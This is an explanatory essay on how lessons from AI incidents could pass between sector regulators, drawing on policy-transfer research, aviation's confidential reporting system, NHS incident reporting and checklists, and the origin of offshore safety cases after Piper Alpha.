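# How lessons from AI failures could move between sector regulators

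## What it takes for a lesson to move from one regulator to another

A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one field, such as medicines, aviation, banking or road vehicles. Each has its own statute, inspectors and ways of hearing about accidents. Artificial intelligence fits this division poorly, because hospitals, banks and employers buy the same kinds of model and sometimes the same product. When an AI system causes or contributes to harm (an AI incident), or could have done so but did not (a near miss), the responsible regulator's findings may be useful to regulators in other fields. The part they can use is the lesson, a statement of why something failed and what would prevent it that is specific enough for someone else to act on.

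Political scientists began studying how policies spread between governments in the late 1960s, and in the 1990s many turned to how governments deliberately learn from each other. Safety researchers have studied, largely separately, how organisations learn from disasters. Most of this work predates modern AI, and most of the political science concerns countries, not regulators within one country, but the two fields still supply most of the vocabulary for describing how lessons move between regulators.

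A machine-learning model applies statistical patterns from past records to new cases, so it can perform badly on people unlike those in the records. If the records include few people over eighty, for example, its error rate for that group can be far above the average the seller advertises. A hospital might use such a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, a bank to estimate who will repay a loan, and an employer to rank job applicants. The harm could be a late diagnosis, a refused loan or an interview that never happens, and a different regulator may hear of each, if any does. All three cases share the same weakness and, up to a point, the same remedy, which is to measure the error rate separately for each group of people before using the model and to keep measuring afterwards.

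### Facts, lessons and rules

If the medical device regulator investigates first, three things can move to other regulators. The first is the facts of the incident, such as which model and hospital were involved, which patients were affected, and how many of them waited too long. The second is the lesson, which here would be roughly that the model was trained on data from too few patients like these, the seller reported only an average error rate, and testing each group separately would have shown the problem. The third is a rule or institution based on the lesson, such as a duty on sellers to publish error rates by group or a public laboratory that does the tests.

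The account of a failure, the rule written in response, and the lesson behind it can each move without the others. A bank supervisor may read about the hospital case and not see how it applies to lending. It may copy the device regulator's rule without the reasoning, and ask lenders for error rates by age and sex when the people credit models misjudge are recent immigrants with short credit histories. Or it may enforce the lesson with its existing powers, so outsiders see no new rule.

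Academics usually call this kind of movement policy transfer. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, describe it as a process in which people use knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas from one political setting, past or present, to develop them in another. Page (2000), in *Future Governance and the Literature on Policy Transfer and Lesson Drawing*, counts only policies and practices already in operation somewhere, arguing that a broader definition would make the Russian Revolution a British, German or Belgian transfer, depending on the nationality one gives to Marx's ideas. Page's definition would include the device regulator's rule but not its unpublished findings. Stone (2017), in *Understanding the transfer of policy failure*, could include both the rule and the findings. She separates "hard" transfer, in which a government adopts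 and enforces a policy developed elsewhere, from the "soft" spread of ideas and knowledge, much of it by think tanks, consultants, law firms and professional associations.

Wolman (2009), in *Policy Transfer*, reports Mossberger's finding that when American states adopted "enterprise zones", the label spread more than the content and was applied to a wide range of local development schemes. The same could easily happen to "bias audit" as regulators borrow the term from one another. Wolman also passes on a point from research on organisations that, strictly speaking, only the people in an organisation can learn. Once someone has acquired knowledge, it must still be distributed inside the organisation, and someone must work out what it means there. If one analyst at the bank supervisor has read the device regulator's report, the supervisor as a body has not yet learned anything from it.

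### Rose on drawing a lesson

Lesson-drawing is the political scientist Richard Rose's term for deciding whether and how a programme used in one place could work in another. Earlier researchers had mostly tracked the order in which American states adopted the same law. Benson and Jordan recount in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* (2011) that critics complained this approach ignored the variety of ways a policy can spread, and that Rose concentrated on officials who voluntarily look for ideas.

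Page summarises the four stages that Rose set out in a 1993 book. First, the official searches for sources of lessons. Second, the official develops a model that describes how the programme works where it already operates. Third, the official creates a lesson from the model by assessing what they could take from the original to produce the same result at home. The last stage is prospective evaluation, which means judging, before anyone adopts the programme, how it is likely to perform in its new setting and what adaptations it needs.

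Once someone mentions the hospital case, the bank supervisor's search is easy, but building a model of how the hospital tests work takes more effort. The supervisor has to find out who runs the group-by-group tests, what data they use, and what happens to a seller whose product fails. Suppose the tests rely on hospitals' follow-up records, which let testers compare the AI's predictions with who turned out to be ill. A bank has no equivalent records for the applicants it turned away, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid. An official who skipped this step would import a test that cannot detect wrongful refusals, the errors of most concern.

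Page gives older examples of the same difficulty. German skills training relied on "master workers" to teach apprentices, and a study by Rose and a colleague concluded that Britain would need to build up a body of such people before it could adopt the system. Reformers admired Sweden's government agencies as a model of efficient management, but the agencies' structure dates from the seventeenth century, when its purpose was to restrict the power of Parliament. Rose (2002) later lengthened the procedure to ten steps in *Ten Steps in Learning Lessons from Abroad*. According to *Understanding programmes and lessons*, the chapter on the first step in his subsequent guidebook, the art lies in telling which features of a foreign programme are essential.

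Rose also offered hypotheses about which programmes transfer well. Page lists seven of them, and the table applies each to moving a group-by-group testing requirement from medical devices to lending.

| A programme travels more easily when | Group-by-group testing, from hospitals to banks |
|---|---|
| it depends little on its original context | The arithmetic is the same anywhere; the follow-up records belong to medicine |
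| other organisations can stand in for those that deliver it | A bank's own model-checking staff could stand in for clinical testers |
| the resources available are similar | The supervisor needs people able to read the results |
| cause and effect are simple | Partly: thin training data is one cause of uneven errors among several |
| the change is small | Small for banks that already test their models, large for those that do not |
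| the two places depend on each other | Strongly, if one company supplies both hospitals and banks |
| policy makers broadly share values | Doctors routinely take age and sex into account; discrimination law often stops lenders from doing so |

Wolman points out that Rose supported these hypotheses with examples but did not test them formally. Others have tested the hypothesis about complexity. Wolman describes a 2009 study by Nicholson-Crotty of 57 policies that spread among American states between 1850 and 2001. It found that simple policies were significantly more likely to spread quickly, as were policies that mattered to a large part of the public. An earlier review of 75 studies of innovation, by Tornatzky and Klein, also found that complexity hindered adoption, while compatibility with existing values and practice and a perceived advantage over what was there before helped it.

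This is decent evidence about speed, but weaker evidence of whether the policy worked once adopted, which matters more for a safety rule. Wolman notes that governments also tend to judge a policy's success by how many others have adopted it, so a weak rule with many adopters can keep spreading. Two sector regulators may also be less alike than American states, which have very similar institutions.

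### How transfers fail

Lesson-drawing, as Rose defines it, is voluntary and fairly rational, but much real borrowing is neither. According to Benson and Jordan, Dolowitz and Marsh coined "policy transfer" in 1996 partly to cover cases in which one government or international body pushes another into adopting something. They organised the subject around questions that later researchers have kept. They asked who transfers policy, and their original answer was elected officials, parties, civil servants, pressure groups, policy entrepreneurs and experts, and supranational institutions; others have since added consultants, think tanks, charities and corporations. These actors may transfer goals, content, instruments, institutions, ideology, ideas or negative lessons. Policy makers look first to their own country's past and then abroad. To describe the degree of transfer, Dolowitz and Marsh used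 Rose's scale, which runs from copying through adaptation and mixtures of several models to inspiration. They also asked why people engage in transfer and what holds them back.

Stone sets out the three ways they say policy transfer can fail. Uninformed transfer happens when the borrower knows too little about how well the policy works where it originated, and why. Incomplete transfer happens when the borrower adopts some features of the policy but omits others that its original success depended on. Inappropriate transfer happens when the two settings differ so much, culturally or economically, that the same policy produces a different outcome.

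Stone's main example is the privatisation that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank urged on poorer countries in the late twentieth century, often as a condition of loans. Privatisation depended on strong property rights and a working legal system, which the lenders frequently did not transfer or allow time to develop. Many countries got corruption instead of the intended results. Stone classes this as both incomplete and inappropriate transfer.

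The bank supervisor could fail in each of these ways with the same rule. It would be uninformed if it adopted group-by-group testing based on a press release, without knowing that the device regulator's own inspectors had found sellers choosing flattering groups. It would be incomplete if it required the tests but no independent check of them. It would be inappropriate if it assumed that a refused loan is discovered the way an untreated illness is. More information fixes an uninformed transfer, but an inappropriate one may require a different rule.

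Stone herself is uneasy with this vocabulary. She argues that policies almost always change as they move, because the people who receive them interpret them, combine them with local practice and keep changing them for years. She prefers the term "translation" and treats error as a source of learning. For a great many policies that seems right. Japan's first postal service, which Page describes, copied British organisation closely and then took decades to fit into the Japanese state, and it would not be very useful to call its early years a failure. The argument is harder to accept in full for safety, since trial and error can harm a second hospital patient or loan applicant. Stone's account still gives regulators reason to expect that a lesson will change as it moves. The change becomes a safety problem when it removes the part that prevented the harm.

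### Learning what not to do

Much of what a regulator learns from an accident is what not to do, such as accepting an average error rate as proof that a model is safe for everyone. Researchers on policy transfer use the term "negative lesson-drawing" for studying someone else's policy and deciding not to follow it. Stone finds few studies of it. In one, British officials drew negative lessons from the American Freedom of Information Act. In another, Canadian policy makers looked at thirty years of heavy American regulation to protect endangered species and moved towards legislation that favoured voluntary stewardship.

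The scarcity arises partly because a decision not to copy rarely produces a document, so anyone who measures learning by counting new rules will miss negative lessons. There are also political reasons for caution. Opponents of a proposal use other people's bad experiences to block it, and governments tend to overlook experience that contradicts their own doctrine. Someone who cites the hospital case to a bank supervisor may want safer lending models, or may want no models in lending.

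Safety researchers have thought more carefully than political scientists about whether somebody else's accident is relevant at all. Toft and Reynolds (2005), in *General organisational learning*, interviewed people about learning from disasters and drew out eight themes. One is organisational isomorphism, or sameness of form, the idea that organisations which look different can share a way of failing. In their book they distinguish four kinds. Event isomorphism covers incidents that come about in different ways but create the same hazardous situation. Cross-organisational isomorphism occurs between separate organisations in one industry, such as two airlines. Common-mode isomorphism occurs between organisations in different industries that use the same component, tool or technique. Self-isomorphism occurs within a single large organisation whose branches work alike, so that what went wrong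 in one can go wrong in another.

AI makes common-mode failures unusually frequent. The shared element can be a technique, as with the model that fails on people missing from its training data, or a single component. Several software firms may build products on one company's general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task and be put into many products), so the same model drafts notes for doctors, answers bank customers' questions and summarises job applications. If the company releases a new version that invents figures slightly more often, all three products may develop the fault in the same week. The device regulator, the bank supervisor and the employment authority would each see what looked like an isolated problem with a local product.

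Sector regulators already suit cross-organisational lessons, because one body oversees all the airlines or all the banks. For a common-mode lesson, there may be no body that oversees all the users. A lesson can also become trivial as it moves between regulators. Choularton (2001) examined organisational learning after disasters and concluded that superficial learning is common and that more fundamental lessons are harder to learn. Withdrawing the faulty version of a product would be superficial learning. A fundamental change would be to stop approving any product on the evidence of averages, which would change a regulator's everyday work.

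### An objection to the whole vocabulary

Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubt that these concepts add much. They argue that lesson-drawing is very similar to conventional accounts of rational policy-making, in which officials look for options and pick the best, and that policy transfer is very hard to define separately from many other forms of policy-making. They also complain that the framework hides the differences between conflicting theories of why transfer happens by putting them under one heading. Their most damaging point is that Dolowitz and Marsh redescribe aspects of failure as different forms of transfer instead of giving independent reasons for the outcome.

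Later work has strengthened the complaint about definition in one respect. Benson and Jordan, who are broadly sympathetic to the field, concede that researchers have stretched the concept of policy transfer until almost any movement of knowledge might count. They defend the concept because more and more researchers use it within larger debates, such as those on European integration and policy innovation, where it does not have to be a complete theory.

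A better defence, at least for safety lessons, starts from Wolman's distinction between policy transfer and governments independently adopting similar policies because they face similar problems. Transfer requires that the adopting government knew something about the policy elsewhere, so an investigator can look for evidence such as a citation, a meeting or an official who changed jobs. Page warns that the evidence is often circumstantial, as when writers infer that Britain borrowed its executive agencies from Sweden because the official in charge knew about the Swedish ones. Page also warns that governments sometimes cite foreign examples to justify decisions they have already made. But when a regulator had no means of knowing what another had found, one can say with some confidence that no lesson reached it.

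The point about failure is largely correct. Calling a failed transfer "incomplete" explains nothing unless one can say which missing feature mattered and how one knows. Rose's procedure partly solves this problem because it asks the borrower to describe in advance what the original depends on. If the bank supervisor writes down that the hospital test relies on follow-up records, then adopts the test without a substitute for them and it fails, the supervisor will have identified the reason beforehand. Dolowitz and Marsh's three types are more useful as warnings to check before adoption than as judgments afterwards.

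### From countries to sectors

Dolowitz and Marsh's framework allows for transfer between policy sectors within one country, but researchers have studied it far less than transfer between countries. Some obstacles are smaller within one country because regulators share a legislature, a legal system and usually a language, so they do not face the differences between federal and unitary states that Page describes as a problem for borrowers. Transfer is also easier to compel. Wolman reports that policies spread quickly when a higher level of government requires them or pays for them, and a legislature can bind many sectors at once, as the EU AI Act does when it obliges companies in many fields to report certain incidents.

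Officials tend to look for lessons in places that feel close to them. Stone says this is why British policy makers turn so readily to North America and other English-speaking countries, and she calls the appropriate lessons they overlook as a result "missed lessons". Among sector regulators, closeness probably depends more on profession than on geography. An aviation official is likely to know her counterparts in other countries' aviation authorities better than she knows the hospital inspectors in her own city, and conferences, journals and professional bodies mostly serve a single field. Statutes also separate regulators. A device regulator may hold a company's test data under a duty of confidence, and a bank supervisor may lack the power to require tests.

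Sectors also differ in what counts as an acceptable error. In medicine, the patient who bears the risk of a treatment is usually the one who benefits from it. In lending, the bank gains from a cautious model while the wrongly refused applicant loses, so a tolerable error rate in one sector gives little guidance for the other.

Stone's own example of a policy that moved between sectors, pay for performance, is discouraging. It began in business, and the United States made it a centrepiece of its 1978 civil service reform. Evaluators have since judged it largely unsuccessful in the federal government, and researchers had found problems with it in private firms as well. Governments in Europe, the United States and Australia have nevertheless kept adopting it. The policy was easy to transfer in most respects, since the idea was simple, its advocates were energetic and it addressed a widely felt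 problem, but its defects moved with it. Borrowing between sectors can go better. The example safety specialists cite most often is hospitals' adoption of near-miss reporting from aviation.

For any AI failure that more than one regulator had reason to care about, five questions follow from this research.

- Who knew? The facts may have sat with a company, a journalist, a regulator or an independent investigator (a body that finds out why an accident happened but neither punishes nor regulates). Within a regulator, the people who knew may not have been the people who could act.
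- Who needed to know? Toft and Reynolds's kinds of sameness help here. If the shared element was a component or a technique, the answer includes regulators whose fields have nothing else in common.
- What carried the lesson? It might be a published report, a database, a shared committee, a consultant or an official who changed jobs, and each tends to carry different things. A database mostly holds facts, while a former inspector may bring the reasoning as well.
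- What was lost? The borrower may have received the facts without the explanation, the rule without the conditions that made it work, or only the label.
- Did anyone have to act? Under a voluntary arrangement a regulator can receive a lesson in full, agree with it and do nothing, whereas a legal duty may produce quick compliance from officials who never understood why the rule was there.

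## Aviation's incident reporting in hospitals

Around 2000, health services in several countries set out to copy the way aviation learns from near misses. The best-known model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA, the US space agency, runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. England's National Health Service (NHS) opened a national reporting system in 2003, and researchers have since described in some detail which parts of aviation's practice it lacked.

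The ASRS exists because a safety lesson learned at one airline did not reach others. On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The US transport accident investigator found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

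### From a pilot's report to other airlines

The FAA started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Within months it asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports, reasoning that more people would report if the regulator never learned their names. NASA's system opened in April 1976 and accepts reports from anyone, including air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Airline and air taxi pilots submitted just over half of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026.

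The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how people who report incidents are protected. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude, notices, and comes back down. She writes an account for NASA and puts her name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so she holds the proof that she reported. The FAA promises never to ask NASA for the report, and a regulation forbids the FAA from using it against her.

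The FAA may still learn of the climb from another source, such as radar records. It can then find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The breach must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in breach during the previous five years, and she must have sent NASA her report within ten days. The scheme does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

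According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they work alongside specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and procedures. They group reports of the same event and pick out those that deserve full analysis. For these, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details before NASA sends back the identification strip. The analyst then classifies the event under standard headings and removes anything that could identify the people involved. The edited report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

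NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an FAA office. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that crews could miss in bad weather. After another, an FAA office said it would correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in a different direction from the controllers' chart. NASA shares other information more slowly, through a monthly newsletter of anonymous accounts, database searches on request and monthly discussions of selected alerts with the FAA. Its reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and talk during critical phases of flight.

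The ASRS cannot order corrective action. Connell, in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, writes that it deliberately neither monitors nor demands such action, because even a subtle appearance of taking sides could make people less willing to report. The drawback of this neutrality is that most alerts and notices went unanswered. ASRS's *Alerting Metrics* show that recipients answered between 24% and 36% of them each year from 1999 to 2006. A recipient who did not reply may still have fixed the problem, so these figures are a better measure of feedback than of safety. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The case for it therefore rests on examples of fixes, the trust of its users and its modest price. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office put the contract cost at about $3 million a year.

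### What England's health service took

In 2000 the Department of Health published *An Organisation with a Memory*, a report by an expert committee under the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson. As Sirrs (2024) recounts in *The Moment of Patient Safety*, the report estimated that one in ten patients admitted to NHS hospitals, over 850,000 a year, were injured by their care, and that up to half of these injuries were preventable. The same mistakes recurred, and the NHS had poor systems for recording and analysing them. Several scandals, including the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol, had made the problem politically urgent.

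Reformers looked mainly to aviation. In 1994 the American physician Lucian Leape had encouraged the comparison by likening the possible death toll from medical harm in the United States to three jumbo-jet crashes every two days. In England, the government set up the National Patient Safety Agency in 2001 and the National Reporting and Learning System, a database of NHS incidents, in 2003. By 2019 the database was receiving over two million reports a year.

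Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has worked on safety in both airlines and hospitals, thinks the volume of reports misled people about how well the system was working. His paper *The problem with incident reporting* illustrates the original ambition with an "orange wire". If a mechanic finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft, every operator of that type of aircraft should quickly hear of it and check theirs. Hospitals adopted the reporting form, but mostly without the arrangements for finding out why something failed and fixing it everywhere. Macrae says that people in health care misunderstood, misapplied or entirely missed fundamental parts of how reporting works.

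Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, describe what hospitals' incident reporting lacked. Companies in industries such as nuclear power typically have their own trained investigators, who analyse equipment, procedures and human factors entirely separately from any process that assigns blame. Their recommendations tend to change the system, for example by redesigning a piece of equipment. In many hospitals, investigations were mixed up with assigning blame, few staff had the expertise, and the resulting actions were often weak. Collecting reports had become almost an end in itself, whereas other industries treat a report as the start of the work.

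The scale of the English system made this worse. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and the NHS filed nearly twenty times as many in 2019. Having two specialists screen each English report, as NASA does, would have required four million readings a year. A reporting system of that size can count falls and medication errors, but its staff have little chance of asking each reporter what happened.

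Hospital staff who reported incidents also had weaker protection. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* (Serou, Sahota and colleagues, 2021) notes that health staff are often unsure which incidents to report and how they will be analysed, and that they fear punishment. Protecting them would not necessarily have required the NHS to send reports to an outside body and keep employers out of the process. In the United States, NASA expected up to about 126,000 ASRS reports in a year at 2025's pace, and thought that airlines would forward some 107,000 of them from their own internal systems. Employers evidently can take part without frightening reporters away, at least where the regulator has said in advance what it will and will not punish.

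Macrae and Stewart draw three principles for translating a practice from one setting to another.

1. Understand how the two settings differ in context, practical work and structure, as well as what they share.
2. Pay close attention to the culture and organisation that support the practice where it already works.
3. Adapt and reinvent the practice with care, instead of importing a ready-made tool.

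The first principle rules out comparing health care as a whole with aviation as a whole. Macrae and Stewart treat health care as perhaps twenty industries, since palliative care and emergency surgery involve very different work, and they note that aviation also includes maintenance engineers and designers. An anaesthetist watching monitors may have more to learn from a nuclear control room than from a cockpit. A family doctor, who works fairly alone and hands patients on to others, may have more in common with an aircraft maintenance engineer. This is close to the model-building stage in Rose's procedure, but it usefully requires the borrower to model its own work too.

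Stewart was medical director of the investigation body that England later set up as a remedy, and Macrae had been a researcher there. They argue from experience and earlier studies and do not test whether hospitals with trained investigators have fewer accidents. Still, the gap they describe is easy to see by comparison with aviation, where NASA's reports go to airlines, manufacturers and officials who already employ people to deal with them.

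### The surgical checklist

Macrae and Stewart's second example is checklists, where researchers have measured results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments.

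*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of the checklist in eight hospitals, each in a different city, in rich and poor countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% of the 3,955 treated afterwards, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes in the same months could have contributed. The hospitals had also volunteered and had trained their staff to use the checklist.

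Ontario allowed checklists to be studied under ordinary conditions, because the province had begun to require its hospitals to publish how consistently they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before and three months after adoption in 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The result is consistent with a modest benefit, perhaps up to a fifth fewer deaths, but it rules out anything like the near-halving in the first study. Ontario's patients also started with a lower risk of dying, and three months is a short time for surgical teams to change their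 habits.

One likely explanation is that hospitals often introduce the checklist to create teamwork, which is not its job in aviation. Macrae and Stewart observe that an airline crew reading a checklist is already a trained team, with standard ways of speaking to one another and regular practice in simulated emergencies. The checklist may also be the only part of a surgical operation that anyone has designed with safety in mind. About one operation in five starts with some equipment missing. Airlines have a separate document for that situation, the minimum equipment list, which can run to more than 400 pages and shows engineers and crews which combinations of faults still allow a safe flight.

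This reading fits the Ontario result, though Urbach and colleagues' design could not show why the effect was small. Hospital staff can tick every box while the surgeon isn't listening, and the compliance records will look the same as if the surgeon were. The Ontario study gives regulators good reason to distrust adoption figures as evidence that a safety measure is being followed in practice.

### A second attempt, with investigators

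England tried again in April 2017, this time with a Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch that took its purpose from the bodies that investigate rail, shipping and air accidents. According to Macrae and Stewart, it was the first national investigator of its kind in health care, and Norway planned a similar one for 2019. Its staff would investigate serious risks across the health system without assigning blame or liability, and would make recommendations to anyone, including hospitals, equipment makers and regulators.

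Hospital investigations differ from transport investigations. Aircraft carry flight recorders, while hospitals routinely capture little data relevant to safety, and much of that is qualitative. Care also follows fewer fixed procedures, so an investigator may have no agreed standard from which to measure a deviation. Investigators need to involve families throughout, since families are often the only people who saw the patient's entire treatment.

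The branch began inside the NHS without its own statute. Parliament passed one in 2022, and in October 2023 a new independent body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), took over the work. The law protects what staff tell HSSIB's investigators, which people in the field call "safe space", and requires organisations to answer its recommendations in writing. NASA has no comparable power over the recipients of its alerts. HSSIB's *Patient safety investigations* page lists recipients including the hospital inspectorate, the medicines and devices regulator, the British Standards Institution and the prison service, so some of its lessons have gone to bodies outside health care.

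The government nearly ended this arrangement. To simplify a crowded field, Penny Dash's July 2025 review of England's patient safety bodies recommended moving HSSIB's functions to the Care Quality Commission, which registers and inspects hospitals. Ministers put the proposal into the Health Bill of 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) records the objections of NHS patient safety managers. They expected conflicts of interest if one organisation both investigated and inspected, and doubted that staff would keep speaking openly, even though ministers had promised to keep the legal protections. Macrae and a parliamentary group on patient safety raised similar concerns.

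Ministers gave way in October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet, updated on 22 October, lists preserving HSSIB's current status among the legislative proposals. The objectors had argued, as the FAA accepted in 1975, that legal protection does not help much if the person deciding whether to speak does not believe in it. Their fear about the merger is still untested, because nobody has compared what hospital staff tell an independent investigator with what they would tell an inspector. Nor has anyone shown how far HSSIB's recommendations have reduced harm.

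### The Dutch programme

In 2023 HSSIB published an introduction to a third idea from aviation, the safety management system (SMS). An SMS is an organised way for a company to manage its own safety. It usually has four parts: leaders who accept responsibility for a written policy, a process for finding and reducing risks, checks on whether the measures work, and training and open communication. Incident reporting is one of several sources of information in an SMS.

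The NHS has not adopted an SMS, so the researchers commissioned to advise it by the government's health research institute looked abroad. *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the Netherlands. The researchers planned to include only countries that said they used an SMS in health care, and early searches suggested that all five did. On closer reading, only the Netherlands qualified. The other four had most of the components, but spread across separate policies and organisations, and the researchers kept them for comparison.

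The Dutch programme ran from 2008 to 2012 in every public hospital. It aimed to halve adverse events and potentially preventable deaths over five years. Each hospital had to introduce a certified safety management system (SMS), built up in stages to meet a national standard written for hospitals. Hospitals also had to follow guidelines on ten priorities, such as preventing patient mix-ups. Incident reports stayed within the hospital and went as high as its board, so they reached the people who could act on them.

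Potentially preventable adverse events fell by 45% between 2008 and 2011/12. After researchers adjusted for changes in patient mix and for similarities among patients in the same hospital, the fall was 30% and no longer statistically significant. Results varied considerably between hospitals and departments. The evaluation covered the programme as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the management system from that of the ten guidelines. Evidence from the other four countries was thinner, since only Australia and Ireland had evaluated their approach nationally. Both found improvements in some areas without a formal SMS. de Bell and colleagues conclude that the Dutch results suggest an SMS is suitable for health care. That seems fair if "suitable" means that hospitals can run one and may benefit, but too strong if it means that they need one.

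### Transfers that worked

Some parts of medicine have borrowed from aviation with better results. For *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), Cooper, Newbower and colleagues interviewed anaesthetists about mistakes and near misses, using a technique psychologists had first developed to study American military airmen. They collected 359 preventable incidents and attributed 82% to human error. Disconnected breathing tubes and mixed-up syringes came up repeatedly, and such findings helped the profession argue for better equipment and monitoring. Anaesthetists later adopted simulator training too. The US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) estimated that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from two in 10,000 in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. Other researchers have disputed the size of that fall, and better drugs and monitors would account for part of it.

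Macrae and Stewart name infections from central venous catheters, tubes that run into a large vein, as another success. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, followed 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that adopted five practices, such as full sterile covering and removing catheters as soon as possible. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. Besides using a checklist, the units put the supplies together on one trolley, allowed staff to stop a doctor who skipped a step, and regularly received their own infection rates. Infections also fell sharply when the programme was repeated in England, although Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, judged that this was probably part of a wider improvement already under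 way.

In both fields, those who borrowed from aviation chose a narrow task that one group of specialists performed often, and they could name the harm they wanted to prevent. They also changed equipment, authority or training when they introduced the new tool. In Michigan, a unit could see within months whether its infections had fallen. A national database covering every kind of incident provides none of these conditions by itself, and a hospital that files more reports cannot tell from the total whether safety has worsened or staff are reporting more honestly.

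### Which kind of failure

Of Dolowitz and Marsh's three kinds of failed transfer, incomplete transfer best fits the English reporting system. The NHS adopted the reporting but left out much of what makes reports useful in aviation, above all trained investigators and a believable promise to protect reporters from punishment. The transfer was also partly uninformed, if Macrae is right that people misunderstood how reporting works in other industries. The planners knew about aviation, but they seem to have understood its forms and databases better than the work that supported them.

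Anaesthetists and intensive care units in the same hospitals adapted ideas from other industries, which suggests that the hospital setting was not the main obstacle to adopting aviation's incident reporting. The argument that hospitals are too different from aviation still has some force. No reform will give a ward a flight recorder, and a system that treats twenty kinds of work alike would probably struggle however many investigators it had. The checklist is a more mixed case. As with reporting, hospitals adopted it without the system that supports it in aviation, but they also expected it to build teams, which airlines do by other means.

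## The safety case: from oil platforms to military aircraft to AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The company that wants to run something dangerous normally writes it, and someone else decides whether to accept it. Like incident reporting in hospitals, the practice has been borrowed by one industry after another. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to carmakers, health care and high-rise buildings.

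Suppose a warehouse wants to run a driverless trolley in aisles where people walk. Its safety case might make a single claim, that the trolley will stop before it hits anyone. The evidence is 500 test runs in which the trolley always stopped at least half a metre short of a dummy. The argument is that those runs resemble ordinary work because the loads and speeds were the same and the dummy stood where people tend to step out. A careful assessor notices that every test took place on a dry floor, although rain blows in at the loading bay. The owner can repeat the tests on a wet floor, or keep the trolley out of the bay and write that limit into the case. If the warehouse later switches to heavier loads, the argument no longer holds and someone has to revise it.

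### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulator

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by the American company Occidental. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates, contains energy secretary John Wakeham's account of Cullen's findings. Cullen blamed failures of communication and weak management control. He also thought that fewer of the men sheltering in the accommodation block might have died if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

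Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. After an earlier accident, the authorities had successfully prosecuted Occidental over its permit-to-work system, the paperwork that controls who may work on which equipment. Cullen criticised the inspection system for paying too little attention to how the company managed safety. The opposition spokesman, Frank Dobson, said there were only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster.

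Cullen's first recommendation, of 106, was that the operator of each installation should submit a safety case to the regulator. The safety case would have to show that the operator had identified and controlled the major hazards, that its safety management was adequate, and that people on board had a refuge and a way to escape. Cullen wanted most regulations to set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. He also wanted a single regulator for offshore safety, inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already oversaw workplace safety on land. Wakeham accepted this, although it took the work away from his own department. Barrell, then head of HSE's new offshore division, remarked in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that weak regulation often gets attention only after a major accident.

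The new regulations took effect in May 1993, and after November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate a platform or drilling rig in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), specialists in its Offshore Safety Division read each case and sent the operator formal notes about their concerns. By March 1995 the division had issued 588 notes of the most serious kind, which meant that HSE would not accept the case until the operator had resolved the problem.

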